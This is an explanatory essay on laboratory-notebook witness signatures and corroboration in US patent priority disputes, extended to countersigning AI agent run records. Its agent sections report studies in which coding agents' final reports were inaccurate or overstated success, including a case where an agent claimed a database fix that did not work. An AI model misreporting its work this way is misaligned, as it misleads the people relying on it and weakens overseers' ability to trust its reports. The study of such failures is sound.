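# Witness signatures on laboratory notebooks and countersignatures on AI agent records

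## What a notebook witness signs and what an AI agent's record contains

A notebook witness is a person who signs and dates a page of another researcher's laboratory notebook, usually under the words "read and understood". For most of the twentieth century, American companies and universities asked their researchers to have their pages witnessed. They did this because, under US patent law until March 2013, a patent went to the first person to make an invention, and an inventor who had to prove a date needed someone else to corroborate it. The witness's signature is a countersignature, which is a second signature on a record that its author has already made or signed.

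AI agents now produce laboratory and engineering records too. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools, such as a command line, a browser or a laboratory instrument. The software around it stores a record of the run. People who depend on that work may want a second party to sign the record, and the custom of witnessing notebooks is a natural precedent to consider.

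### The notebook routine

Under the model instructions in Wolters Kluwer's *Establishing Priority of Invention in the USA*, a guide for companies, the company gives each researcher a bound notebook with a serial number. The researcher writes in ink, during the work or right after it, and begins each experiment with its object and the intended procedure. The researcher crosses out mistakes with a single line, so that the original stays legible, and draws a line through any blank space on a page. Photographs and printouts are taped or stapled in, each with its own signature. The researcher signs and dates each page when it is full, or at the end of the day if it is not. Then a co-worker or supervisor who understands the work and is not a co-inventor reads the page, and signs and dates it under the handwritten words "Read and Understood" or "Verified". Once a quarter, whoever keeps the inventory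 of notebooks checks the ones in use for entries without a witness.

The strict rules about paper are meant to make a notebook's dates reliable. The National Cancer Institute's *Guide for Keeping Laboratory Records* (1999) ruled out loose-leaf binders because anyone can alter or remove their pages, and the Patent Office therefore did not trust them.

A good witness could understand the work and had no claim to it. *Laboratory Record Keeping* (1997), a guide for scientists in the journal *Nature Biotechnology*, recommended technicians who had helped to carry out an invention but not to think of it, and added that the witness should be easy to reach for the next several years. Oregon State University's *Proper Maintenance of a Laboratory Notebook* is stricter and excludes anyone who contributed directly to the work, including such technicians. They know most about what happened but are less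 detached than someone who did not take part. There was little dispute about timing, and Oregon State asks for a witness's signature every day if possible and at least every week.

Many guides were vague about what the witness knew. The clearest is *Lab Notebooks and Record Keeping Procedures*, from the University of Puerto Rico at Mayagüez (UPRM). If the page describes an idea, the witness signs that they have read and understood it. If the page describes an experiment, the university wants the witness to sign that they were present and saw what the page describes. Someone who has only read the page knows only what it says, while someone who watched the experiment can testify to it from personal knowledge.

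The National Cancer Institute's 1999 brochure had the witness sign "that you did the work recorded". Only someone who had watched the work could honestly sign that, yet the brochure asked only for somebody familiar with the field and not directly involved in the research. The institute's current web page, *Guide for Keeping Laboratory Records*, now uses "read and understood", which claims less and is easier to sign truthfully. Wolters Kluwer combines the two, since its witness signs under "Read and Understood" but by doing so attests that the description is true. The same guide advises a researcher whose breakthrough test had no witness to repeat it in front of one as soon as possible, which suggests that reading the page afterwards is not as good as watching the test.

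### The patent terms behind it

Under the old American first-to-invent system, the date of invention could override the date of filing. When two parties claimed the same invention, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) held an interference, a proceeding to decide which of them had invented it first. USPTO's *2138 Pre-AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(g)* (2024), a chapter of the office's manual for examiners, divides inventing into two parts.

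Conception is the mental part of inventing, in which the inventor forms a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The idea must be clear enough for a skilled person to carry it out without extensive experiments or further inventing. The inventor need not know that the invention will work, but a hope that something will turn out well does not count as conception.

An actual reduction to practice required that someone had built the thing or performed the process, with every element in dispute present, and that it had worked for its intended purpose. The inventor also had to recognize at the time that it worked. Filing a patent application counted as a constructive reduction to practice, even without a working example.

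The first to reduce the invention to practice normally won, unless a rival had conceived it earlier and kept working on it. Suppose Ann has the idea in January and Ben has it in March, but Ben builds a working device in May and Ann builds hers in June. Ann wins if she can show reasonable diligence, meaning steady work or good excuses for any gaps, from just before Ben's conception until her own device worked. A few weeks of notebook entries could therefore decide who got the patent.

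An inventor stands to gain from remembering an early date, so the law required corroboration, meaning evidence for the inventor's account that does not come from the inventor. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, applied that rule in *Hahn v. Wong* (1989), among other cases. According to FindLaw's *Ignore U.S. Research Record Keeping Principles*, corroboration generally came from a non-inventor who had known of, seen or read about the work when it happened and had understood it. Co-inventors could not corroborate each other. The word "understood" in the notebook formula comes from this requirement, because a signature from somebody who could not follow the page was poor evidence of what the page disclosed.

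*Laboratory Record Keeping* gives an invented example of a chemist whose notebook dates his discovery of a cancer drug to January 15, 1995. A competitor can prove that he made the same discovery by April 1. Because the chemist's records are poor and lack proper corroboration, the patent board accepts no date for him before June 1, and he loses a patent worth about $20 million a year.

The two parts of inventing also explain the two kinds of witness. Conception happens in the inventor's head, so a colleague can only confirm that by a certain day the inventor had written the idea down, or explained it to them, in a form they could follow. A colleague can watch an experiment as it happens.

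The America Invents Act ended this system for new applications. The United States moved to a first-inventor-to-file rule on March 16, 2013, according to USPTO's *First Inventor to File (FITF) Resources*. The shorter label "first-to-file" is only partly accurate because what an inventor discloses before filing still affects their rights, as Brookings' *The United States Transitions to a First Inventor to File Patent System* explains.

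### How an agent's run becomes a record

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a harness, the software that runs the model, passes on its requests and usually records what happened. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the essential feature as a closed loop in which the model's output triggers an action and the result goes back to the model as new input.

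*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents one such loop. The harness first loads the model's instructions and the list of tools. It then assembles the conversation so far and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a finished answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as a shell command to run the tests. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, collects the output, checks whether the accumulated text is too long, and repeats the loop. The run ends when the model gives a finished answer.

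The record is the stored account of all this: messages, tool calls, tool outputs, files and the final report. In Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, the entry for a single model call has fields for the model's name, the messages it received, the tools available, the settings, the output, any error, the raw request and the completion time (UK AISI, *inspect_ai.event*). Menzo and colleagues would also keep software versions, any human interventions and the reason the run stopped, but many records contain less than this.

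A notebook page has one author, who also did the work, but an agent's record has several. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the record's contents by who wrote them. Some passages are the agent's own words, which the paper calls narration. Others are tool outputs, which the harness saves. A third kind comes from a party outside the harness, and an ordinary record may have none of it. The same line, such as "14 tests passed", has different value as evidence depending on where it came from. The model may have composed it for its final message, the test program may have printed it and the harness copied it in, or a separate server that the harness does not control may have run the tests and kept its own log.

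Even the tool output reaches the record through the harness. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, treat the log of tool calls as the one account that the agent does not write, and they use it to check the agent's statements. That is a reasonable check on the model, but not on the harness. Dai and colleagues point out that whoever examines the run later can only trust that the harness recorded it completely and accurately.

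### The final report and the record beneath it

Most people who delegate work to an agent read its final report and perhaps glance at the result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of the work these reports cover, using SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls, about 65 for each session that had any. They matched each claim in a report to at most one logged action and found that a report referred to about one action in eleven. When they gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent must have taken, it recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

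These figures can understate what a report covers, because a sentence like "I updated the configuration files" can describe a dozen edits but would count for one. A summary also has to omit some detail, and one that listed 65 tool calls would be useless. A more serious problem for anyone asked to sign is that coverage was no lower in sessions that later needed human correction, so they could not treat a thin report as a warning. As the work departed from the agent's original plan, the reports also increasingly described the plan rather than the work.

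In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used sessions from the same collection to check whether the reports were true. They compared 435 final reports with the underlying records and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the record established. The lack of a test did not by itself count against a claim. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, 69.3% overstated the success of the task.

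In one of their cases, a developer asked an agent to repair a database that kept reporting missing tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them. When the developer restarted the server, the same errors appeared. The new code split its instructions into chunks and discarded any that began with a comment, which all of them did. A witness who checked the record could have correctly confirmed that the agent made the edit, even though the database was still broken.

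### A notebook in which agents write

Agents already write in laboratory notebooks. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (Penkov and Shen, 2026) describes APS ELN, which a materials laboratory uses to record its coatings and measurements. Penkov owns the company that makes the software. Language-model agents made 2,043 (26%) of the notebook's 7,710 writes between March and October 2026, though 269 of the agents' writes were a single batch import of older results. People typically left 9 to 23 seconds between writes, while agents left one or two.

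The notebook's audit trail records the account and time of each write, and marks those that came through the agents' interface. It is still harder to tell who wrote an entry than it is on paper. Some agent entries went in under Penkov's own account. Others went in under an agent account shared by an agent that ran experiments and a second process that wrote notebook entries from that agent's session logs. Entries from the second process are summaries of those logs, one step removed from the work. But in the two agent-written studies that Penkov and Shen traced, the agents named a source file for every number they reported, and the numbers that the researchers spot-checked matched the files. The people in the laboratory had mostly typed in values without linking them to a source file.

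A laboratory can also divide the writing between an agent and a person. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a related notebook in which the agent had its own account and recorded the coatings it deposited, while a person attached the measurement files and every value used to score the agent. The agent could not alter those measurements, and at least one person had handled evidence that the agent did not produce.

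A person who countersigns a page in such a notebook will usually read it after the work is done, because entries two seconds apart come too fast to watch. The witness therefore knows the work only from the record. They may have read the final report alone, or the tool calls beneath it, or the measurement files as well. They may understand the physics and know nothing about the software that stored the account. "Read and understood" would fit any of these people, so it doesn't show how much the signer read or which parts they understood.

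## What a witness signature proved in patent priority disputes

When two inventors claimed the same invention, the Patent Office and the courts generally took a colleague's "read and understood" signature as evidence that a notebook page existed by a certain date, but not that anyone had done the work described on it. An inventor who needed to prove an experiment had to provide further evidence.

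### Why an inventor's own account was not enough

In *Jex v. Wiese* (1959), a Patent Office panel explained why it would not simply believe a reputable scientist. The panel wrote that scientists accept each other's reports on faith, knowing that someone may later disprove or modify them, but that the law does not and instead prefers a sworn witness "who has too little to gain and too much to lose by perjury". The Board of Patent Appeals and Interferences quoted the passage in *Hahn et al. v. Wong* (1989).

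The panel admitted that this was awkward for a researcher of known integrity. But everyone believes himself honest, and more honest than his opponent, so a tribunal cannot settle a dispute by crediting each side's integrity. The panel expected that without the requirement, less scrupulous people would fabricate records. It thought a research scientist would do better to share a laboratory with someone else, as some companies already required.

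A notebook does not solve the problem, because the inventor writes it. The Federal Circuit explained in *Medichem, S.A. v. Rolabo, S.L.* (2006) that only the inventor's testimony needs corroboration, and that a court may give a notebook whatever weight it deserves. But an unwitnessed notebook cannot prove a reduction to practice on its own, even if the judge finds the inventor entirely believable.

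Courts also worried about honest mistakes. *In Finnigan's Wake*, Hird's 2001 law-review note, describes the Supreme Court's *Barbed Wire Patent Case* of 1892. Twenty-four people testified that they had seen a barbed fence like the patented one years before the patent application. One said that his horse had bloodied its nose on the barbs at an Iowa county fair, and another witness still had scars on his face. The trial court doubted that they could all be lying. The Supreme Court upheld the patent anyway, reasoning that witnesses forget, make mistakes and tend to remember what the party calling them wants them to remember. A signature made the week the work was done at least does not depend on anyone's memory decades later.

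### Hahn v. Wong

In *Hahn v. Wong* (1989), the Federal Circuit ruled on the wording that companies were telling their witnesses to sign. Pui Wong, whose rights belonged to Shell, applied for a patent on a solid polymer on December 23, 1985. Stephen Hahn and Robert Kirchhoff of Dow Chemical applied for one on the same polymer on June 9, 1986. Because Dow filed more than three months after Shell, it had to submit evidence at the outset that would be enough to win if Shell relied on its filing date alone.

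Hahn swore in an affidavit that he had made such polymers before Wong's filing date. He attached pages from his notebooks and reduced-size copies of graphs from five kinds of chemical analysis, but did not explain what the graphs meant.

Two of his colleagues also swore affidavits. David Hughes, who led a research project on making polymers, had read and understood pages 6 to 32 of one notebook and pages 5 to 52 of another, and had signed the last page of each range. William Harris, a senior research chemist, had read and understood a single page. Neither was an inventor and both knew the field, so they fitted the usual advice on choosing a witness.

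Dow's notebooks had a printed block for the witness to complete, and the Board's decision reproduces one. The signer stated that he had read the entries and understood their subject matter, that the pages had no unfilled or uncancelled space, and that the handwriting was Hahn's. The signature was dated October 10, 1984, more than fourteen months before Wong filed. The block had no line to state whether the signer had seen any of the experiments.

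The copies sent to Wong lacked dates, but Hughes's affidavit described them as otherwise true photocopies. Neither Hughes nor Harris said that Hahn had performed the experiments, and neither explained the graphs. Their affidavits showed them only to be readers, meaning witnesses who were not present at the work and know it only from the record.

In August 1988 the official in charge of the case told Dow that its evidence was inadequate. Dow sent more, and its lawyers explained that they had not fully understood that corroboration had to be independent of the inventor. The Board considered the issues important enough to convene an enlarged panel of seven, which ruled five to two against Dow. The majority held that ignorance of the law did not excuse leaving out the new evidence the first time, so it refused to consider that evidence and awarded priority to Wong.

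The majority found two faults in the original affidavits. Hughes and Harris described nothing they had done or observed themselves, so they had no knowledge of the work apart from what Hahn had written. They also did not swear that they had read the pages before Wong's filing date. The date in the signature block did not make up for this omission, because nobody had testified that Hughes wrote it on that day.

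The two dissenters thought it unreasonable to suppose that Hughes had signed on any day other than the one next to his name. They pointed out that an infrared spectrum, one of Hahn's five kinds of graph, identifies a compound much as a fingerprint identifies a person and is almost impossible to produce without the compound. They also cited *Grasselli v. Dewing* (1976), in which an appeals court said that a tribunal may find corroboration in the dated signature of a witness who understands the field, especially on an authentic page from an organized research program. They would have considered Dow's additional evidence and let the case continue.

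The Federal Circuit agreed with the majority, though it was slightly more generous about the date. It accepted that the affidavits showed that the pages "existed on a certain date", but found that they did not independently confirm what the pages said. The graphs did not help Hahn, because someone else would have had to show that they represented the claimed polymer.

Hahn may well have made the polymer in 1984, and no one found that he hadn't. Dow lost because two competent readers of his notebook could not settle whether he had. A colleague who had watched him make the polymer, or an analyst who had tested a sample, might have changed the result.

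### What counted as independent evidence

The Federal Circuit applied the definition of corroboration from *Reese v. Hurst* (1981). An inventor could either call a witness who had seen the actual reduction to practice or present evidence of surrounding facts and circumstances that did not depend on information from the inventor.

In *Reese*, a chemist working alone and in secret had tested a method of recovering uranium. A consultant to the project had read about the tests in the chemist's letters and discussed the results with him, but this did not count as corroboration because the consultant knew only what the chemist had told him. No witness had signed or seen the chemist's notebooks until the dispute began, so they carried no more weight than the chemist's own testimony, as the Federal Circuit later recalled in *Medichem*.

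In *Berry v. Webb* (1969), the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals considered a witness who had been present for the experiment. The court heard patent appeals until the Federal Circuit took over its work in 1982. Kenneth Berry of DuPont had grown tiny crystals of aluminum oxide, and researchers at Union Carbide claimed the same invention. One of the two disputed claims required needle-like crystals between 3 and 50 microns wide. The Patent Office board agreed that Berry had made the crystals, but found that only his own notes showed their width.

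Berry's laboratory partner, Simmons, testified that he was in the laboratory during the experiments, observed the work and understood the recorded results. He had also signed the notebook. The court decided this was enough. It added that Berry had no reason to falsify the widths, since he could hardly have foreseen a dispute over those limits.

The second claim was for flat crystals and specified a thickness. Simmons could support what Berry had recorded, but Berry's notes gave only widths for these crystals. Nobody had recorded the thickness, so Berry failed to prove his case.

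Eastman Kodak won on testimony and paperwork in the Federal Circuit's *Lacotte v. Thomas* (1985). Its inventors had a method for copying video discs, and their rival's French application dated from May 7, 1975. The rival objected that Kodak's case rested on one notebook page with a handwritten date of March 6. But a colleague testified that he had given the inventor the necessary materials before that day, and there were requisition forms for other supplies. Another colleague remembered examining discs copied by the new method before May. Neither colleague needed to have watched the copying, because together they confirmed the materials supplied for it and the discs it produced.

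A reader's signature was stronger evidence of conception than of reduction to practice, because the page itself contained the idea in dispute. In *Medichem*, the Federal Circuit noted that notebooks were still useful after *Hahn* for corroborating conception, which requires less stringent proof than reduction to practice. It also cited a decision from the previous month in which unwitnessed notebooks were not enough on their own to prove conception.

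The same evidence can therefore corroborate conception but not reduction to practice. In *Brown v. Barbacid*, the Federal Circuit held that a colleague's testimony, taken with the inventor's notebooks, was enough to corroborate conception, but the testimony was not specific enough to corroborate an actual reduction to practice.

### The rule of reason

Courts once applied the corroboration requirement more rigidly, but by the late 1960s they were using a "rule of reason", under which a tribunal considers all the relevant evidence together and asks whether it makes the inventor's account believable. According to Hird, the factors courts use to assess a corroborating witness include the witness's relationship to the person they support, their interest in the outcome, how much time has passed, how detailed their testimony is and how well they know the subject.

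The rule requires some evidence that does not come from the inventor, but it does not require a witness who watched the inventor work or independent proof of every detail. Three successful cases show how flexibly a tribunal could apply the rule.

In *Anderson v. Pieper* (1971), the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals accepted the notebook of a chemist who had died. DuPont had to show that its inventors had carried out a process for making solid polyethylene before June 9, 1954, the rival's priority date. One of the inventors, William Truett, had mixed the ingredients in his laboratory in early March and taken them to DuPont's High Pressure Laboratory. Three employees there heated the mixture in a steel tube under pressure with ethylene gas, recovered a product, and recorded the work. All three testified, but none of them could say that the product was solid.

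A Dr. Merckling had tested the product, and his notebook recorded that it was solid polyethylene. Other people had signed his entries within days, but they had not seen the tests, and Merckling had died by the time of the case. The Patent Office board dismissed the notebook as hearsay, but the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals reversed the decision. People who knew Merckling's handwriting and the laboratory's practices had authenticated the entries. DuPont needed the entries to prove only one point, which was hardly in doubt because the rival's own application suggested that the process yielded a solid under a wide range of conditions.

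Merckling's witnesses knew no more about his tests than Hughes knew about Hahn's, but Merckling was not an inventor, so his notebook was itself independent evidence. Hahn's notebook contained only the account that Dow needed to corroborate.

In *Berges v. Gottstein*, the inventor won with a notebook that nobody had witnessed. The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals' *Berges v. Gottstein* (1980) concerned a new antibiotic that Berges, a SmithKline chemist, said he had made in March 1974. Bristol-Myers had a filing date of September 3. No one had seen Berges combine the ingredients, but many of his colleagues had handled something on either side of that step:

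- Two chemists each made one of the two starting compounds and gave it to him, knowing what he meant to do with it.
- An analytical laboratory measured the carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen in his product. The first batch was impure, and the second matched the expected formula well.
- One microbiologist tested a sample against bacteria in the laboratory and another tested it in mice, where it worked at much lower doses than a drug already on sale.
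- His supervisor received a reference sample, the test results and routine progress reports.

The Patent Office board thought all this rested on hearsay, because everyone had relied on Berges to tell them what the compound was. The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals disagreed. It conceded that the chemical analysis alone showed only a good probability that the sample was the right compound. But the starting materials had no other likely use, the tests gave the results expected of such an antibiotic, and the record contained no conflicting evidence. The analysts and microbiologists had also written their own reports at the time, just as a second writer outside an agent's harness would make its own record.

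The court contrasted this with *Mikus v. Wachtel* (1976), in which the inventor also had an unwitnessed notebook and independent analyses, but some of the analyzed samples lacked the label that the inventor used to mark a necessary step as complete. The court said that the "web" of evidence in that case lacked cohesion, and later decisions used the phrase for cohesive evidence like Berges's.

Dow tried to rely on *Berges*, but its two affidavits and set of graphs did not form the kind of connected evidence found in that case. Berges won even though his notebook, unlike Dow's, had no witness. His colleagues could each swear to something they had made, measured or received.

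A more recent case shows that a party can prove earlier work with few written records. In *Dionex Softron GmbH v. Agilent Technologies, Inc.* (2023), the Federal Circuit considered a priority dispute over a method of raising a liquid sample to pump pressure in an instrument that separates chemicals. Agilent said that its inventor, Wolfgang Kretz, had a working prototype by June 1, 2007, six months before Dionex's earliest date. It produced no laboratory notebooks, photographs or research reports from the time. It relied mainly on testimony from two co-workers who had worked near Kretz and seen the prototype.

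One of them, Martin Bäuerle, also identified a document that showed the prototype's layout. The file was created in April 2006 and last modified in November 2008, so its dates did not prove what it showed in 2007. The Patent Office board accepted Bäuerle's word that it had shown the layout by June 2007. Dionex objected that he did not know how the prototype's fluid lines were arranged. The Federal Circuit replied that "omniscience is unnecessary" and that Bäuerle had understood enough to know that the prototype carried out every step of the claimed method.

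The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Only Minimal Evidence Needed to Satisfy Corroboration Requirement in Priority Contests* (2023), read the decision as setting a low threshold for corroboration. That may overstate the ruling, because the court considered only whether substantial evidence supported the board's finding, and it might also have upheld a decision not to believe Bäuerle. The question now affects few inventors, because interferences remain only for applications from before the 2013 change in the law. Later applicants have derivation proceedings, which determine whether one party took the invention from the other.

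### Pages signed late or never

A late signature did not necessarily make a notebook useless as evidence. In *Berry*, Simmons usually signed some time after the experiments. He mistakenly said that one X-ray report was already attached when he signed, but the report was dated after his signature. The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals believed him because the mistake had an adequate explanation and another technician's testimony agreed with his. Simmons had seen the work, so his knowledge of it did not depend on when he signed.

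The delay was longer in *Hybritech Incorporated v. Monoclonal Antibodies, Inc.* (1986), a Federal Circuit case about a patent on antibody-based tests. The trial court had found no credible evidence that Hybritech made the invention before May 1980. According to *Objective Tests (RCTA)* on Bill Goodwine's Wiki, the Federal Circuit accepted the notebooks as credible evidence even though witnesses had signed them months or about a year late. A late signature can show that the page existed by the day of signing, but the inventor needs other evidence for any earlier date.

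Missing signatures did more harm when the notebook was also badly kept. In *Gortatowsky v. Anwar* (1971), decided by the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, nobody had witnessed the inventor's pages. He admitted keeping the entries in chronological order only "to a degree" and sometimes leaving blanks to fill in later. The court could not tell whether the notebook had existed in its final form on the dates he claimed. The instruction to draw a line through empty space is meant to prevent this doubt.

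*Medichem* combined several of these problems. Two drug makers in Barcelona both claimed a process for making loratadine, the active ingredient in the allergy medicine Claritin. Rolabo had applied for its patent on February 26, 1997. Medichem applied three months later but said that it had carried out the process in the spring of 1996. It offered three main pieces of evidence, and the Federal Circuit found each of them weak:

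- Chemical spectra showed that the inventors had loratadine, but not which process they had used to make it. They might have been enough if the patent had been for the compound.
- The inventors' own notebooks had no witness and were not independent.
- The notebook of Lola Casas, an employee who was not an inventor, had dates but no signatures. Casas did not testify. One of the inventors did, and said that she and Casas had sometimes written in each other's notebooks.

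Casas's notebook could have corroborated Medichem's case as Merckling's corroborated DuPont's. Merckling was dead, but people other than the inventors had authenticated his entries. Medichem did not call Casas to testify and relied on an inventor to identify her entries, and a record loses most of its value as corroboration if only the inventor can say who wrote it.

Medichem had also admitted to fraudulently backdating documents about an earlier experiment, from 1995. The trial judge thought it had done this mainly to cover up a failure to comply with regulations, and still awarded it priority. The Federal Circuit reversed him because the evidence as a whole was too weak to corroborate the inventors.

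### Objections to the rule

An honest inventor who worked alone could lose a patent under this rule. In *Allen v. Blaisdell et al.* (1952), the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals conceded that the rule might seem harsh, since no inventor could win on oral testimony alone, "no matter how honest and truthful he may be". But the court feared that without the rule, fraud and perjury might virtually destroy the patent system.

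Documents do not always corroborate an inventor's testimony. In *Apator v. Kamstrup*, a 2018 Federal Circuit decision described in Mondaq's *Swearing Behind Don't Get Stuck in a Catch-22 of Corroboration*, the patent owner had emails and drawings. They supported the inventor's story only if one first accepted his explanation of them, which was the testimony that needed corroboration.

Medichem's backdating shows that the fear of fraud had a basis. It also shows how hard fraud can be to judge, since the trial judge knew about the backdating and still found for the company. A rule that disregards how honest an inventor seems will sometimes make an honest inventor lose, but the tribunal doesn't have to guess whether the inventor is honest.

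The complaint that *Berges* and *Hahn* are inconsistent has some force. The decisions mostly agree, because Berges's colleagues had independent knowledge and Hahn's did not show any, but their treatment of spectra is harder to reconcile. Both inventors relied on spectra that would be nearly impossible to fake without the compound. Berges had recorded his himself, and the court gave them weight without asking anyone to interpret them, while Hahn needed an independent explanation of his. The Federal Circuit distinguished the cases by noting that the board in *Berges* had never questioned what the spectra showed, and that stricter procedural rules had come in since. These differences are real, but they concern how the cases were argued more than what the spectra could prove.

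Federal Circuit panels also disagreed about whether a disinterested witness's testimony needed corroboration. Hird compares two decisions from 1999, both about testimony meant to invalidate someone else's patent. In *Thomson v. Quixote*, the court let a jury rely on two engineers who had nothing direct to gain, saying that corroboration was necessary only for an inventor with a stake in the result. Less than six months later, in *Finnigan v. International Trade Commission*, a different panel required corroboration for any witness whose testimony alone would invalidate a patent. That panel said the two decisions were consistent, but Hird considers them irreconcilable.

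Later writers took up the same disagreement. Underwood's *Impeaching Finnigan and Realigning the Corroboration Standard for Uninterested Single Witness Testimony* (2007) examined whether courts should have a fixed rule for testimony from a single uninterested witness or judge it case by case. Turner's *The Future of the Corroboration Requirement in Patent Law* (2008) argued for a clear and strict standard.

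Hird distinguishes between inventors and other witnesses. Inventors keep notebooks and can easily ask a colleague to sign them, so a court may fairly be suspicious of an inventor who has only a recollection. But a stranger who once saw an invention on sale had no reason to keep a record. Under *Finnigan*, that person's uncorroborated testimony could not invalidate a patent, although it could be enough to convict someone of arson.

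## What a witness can still prove since the America Invents Act

An earlier date of invention no longer wins a US patent if the application's effective filing date is March 16, 2013 or later. The effective filing date is the application's own filing date or that of an earlier application whose date it can properly claim. Suppose again that Ann has an idea in January, that Ben has the same idea in March, and that a colleague signs Ann's notebook page the day she writes it. If Ben files first and did not get the idea from Ann, her witnessed page will not win her the patent.

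The America Invents Act removed the main reason for having notebooks witnessed. Witnesses can still help in a few kinds of dispute, but most of these depend on who told whom about an invention, who contributed what to it, or who was already using a process. A colleague who has only read a notebook page often doesn't know any of these things.

### Patents still under the old law

The old rules still govern patents whose claims all have effective filing dates before March 16, 2013. *AI-assisted inventions*, a record-keeping guide from the law firm McDonald Hopkins, gives the life of a utility patent as up to 20 years from filing, so the last applications under the old law can support patents until March 2033. Some will last until March 2034, because an inventor could secure a date with a provisional application, which doesn't start the 20 years, and file the full application within a year.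 Extensions for delays at the Patent Office or in drug approval can add more time. After a patent expires, its owner can still sue over infringement in the six years before the suit, so a few witnessed notebooks could still matter around 2040.

The law blog IP Update describes an April 2026 decision in which the Federal Circuit still applied the old law to a patent on reprogramming engine controllers, with a priority date in March 2001. That decision depended on an early sale, but owners of old-law patents can still use a corroborated invention date to show that they invented before a publication that would otherwise defeat their patent.

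Some interferences begun under the old system have also continued. In one over gene editing, the Federal Circuit vacated the Patent Office board's decision on conception, according to Mondaq's *PTAB Overly Relied on Statements of Doubt in Determining Conception*. The board had focused on the scientists' own doubts about whether their idea would work. The court said the board should have asked whether a skilled person could have carried out the idea with routine methods, without requiring certainty of success. A colleague who read and understood the idea at the time could give useful evidence on that point.

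### Derivation and the Valentine's Day emails

An inventor who files second can still win a derivation proceeding by showing that the first filer took the idea from them. The Federal Circuit first reviewed a derivation proceeding under the America Invents Act in *Global Health Solutions LLC v. Selner* (2025), which concerned a wound ointment. In the ointment, tiny droplets of disinfectant stay suspended in petroleum jelly without an emulsifier, which can irritate the skin. The key step was heating the jelly and the disinfectant separately, to different temperatures, before mixing them.

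Marc Selner, a podiatrist with a background in chemistry, applied for a patent on August 4, 2017. Global Health Solutions applied four days later and named its founder, Bradley Burnam, as the inventor. The two men had worked together a few years earlier, when their companies shared an office. Global Health Solutions said Burnam had thought of the heating step and told Selner about it.

The court held that the second filer must show that its inventor conceived the invention and communicated it to the first filer before the first filer applied. The first filer can answer by proving that he conceived it independently before he received that communication, even if he was not the first to conceive it. Crowell & Moring's *If You're Not First, You're Last* (2025) points out that the first filer has no initial burden, which is an advantage in litigation. The court left open how strong the second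 filer's proof must be, because both sides had accepted the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not.

The board decided the case on two emails from February 14, 2014. Selner explained the process in detail in an email to Burnam at 12:55 p.m., and the board found that Burnam had conceived it and emailed it to Selner by 4:04 p.m. The board wrongly asked who had conceived the process first, as it would in an interference. The Federal Circuit considered the error harmless because Selner had the idea before Burnam and so could not have taken it from him.

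Selner relied on emails rather than a witnessed notebook. A law clerk working for his attorney testified that she had opened his AOL account and exported the emails without changing them. Global Health Solutions objected that the emails were only Selner's own words. The court replied that nobody disputed they were genuine, and that a tribunal deciding conception can read a genuine document for itself. It added that AOL's server, not Selner, had generated the dates, times and addresses.

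The board also had some evidence from Burnam himself. His afternoon email was worded similarly to Selner's earlier one, and in April he wrote to Selner's daughter about the "magic goo" that Selner had "invented".

AOL's server was a second writer, meaning a party outside the inventor's control that kept its own record of events as they happened. The server could not have understood the chemistry, but in this dispute its log was better evidence than a colleague's signature because it showed that the message had reached Burnam, whereas a signature would have shown that a page existed. The email's content also mattered because, unlike the emails in *Apator*, it described the process without needing Selner's explanation.

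The server log could not show where Selner had got the idea. Global Health Solutions argued that the board had found only that he possessed the invention by 12:55 p.m., not that he had conceived it, but the court rejected that reading. A person who had heard the two men discuss the ointment beforehand could have given direct evidence of where the idea came from. Companies that share ideas with partners should therefore want a witness at the meeting who can testify about who explained what to whom. A witness to an experiment would have added little, because Selner never made the ointment and the court held that he didn't need to.

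Derivation cases are too rare to justify witnessing every page. Crouch (2025), in *Love Letters Gone Wrong*, calls them narrow and rare exceptions to the first-to-file rule. They can also take years. In one case, Global Health Solutions petitioned in August 2017, the board opened the proceeding in April 2022, and the appeal ended in August 2025.

### Disputes over who is an inventor

A patent must still name its true inventors under the America Invents Act. In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, decided in April 2026, the Federal Circuit held two patents on cable railings invalid because they omitted an inventor. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) reports that Fortress's owner and an employee developed the railings with help from two people at a Chinese quality-control firm, who suggested changes to the tensioning mechanism. The patents named only the owner and the employee.

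During the lawsuit, Fortress conceded that both outsiders were co-inventors. It found one and added him as an inventor. The other, Hua-Ping Huang, had left his employer years earlier, and nobody could find him. A court can correct the list of inventors only after notice to everyone concerned, so Fortress could not add Huang.

Fortress already knew what Huang had contributed, so a witness could not have helped it, though up-to-date contact details might have. Witnesses can help when people disagree about their contributions. Under the *Pannu* factors, named after a 1998 Federal Circuit case, a joint inventor must contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice. The contribution must also be significant relative to the whole invention and go beyond explaining what the field already knew. Someone who attended the design meeting can say who proposed a particular part and how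 the others responded.

Someone who only reads a notebook page usually cannot prove whose idea it records, because the researcher may have written down somebody else's suggestion. A colleague who reads a page and proposes an improvement that ends up in the patent may be a co-inventor, and is no longer a suitable witness for that part of the work. A lot of money may be at stake, because each co-inventor is presumed to own a share of the whole patent and can use the invention without paying the others.

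### The prior-user defense

The prior-user defense lets a business keep using an invention it was already using before someone else sought a patent on it, though the patent stays valid. Under section 273 of the patent statute, the business must have used the invention commercially in the United States, in good faith, at least a year before the patent's effective filing date. If the patent owner published the invention before filing, the year can be counted back from the publication date instead. The business must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. It generally cannot use the defense against a patent on an invention that belonged to a university when it was made.

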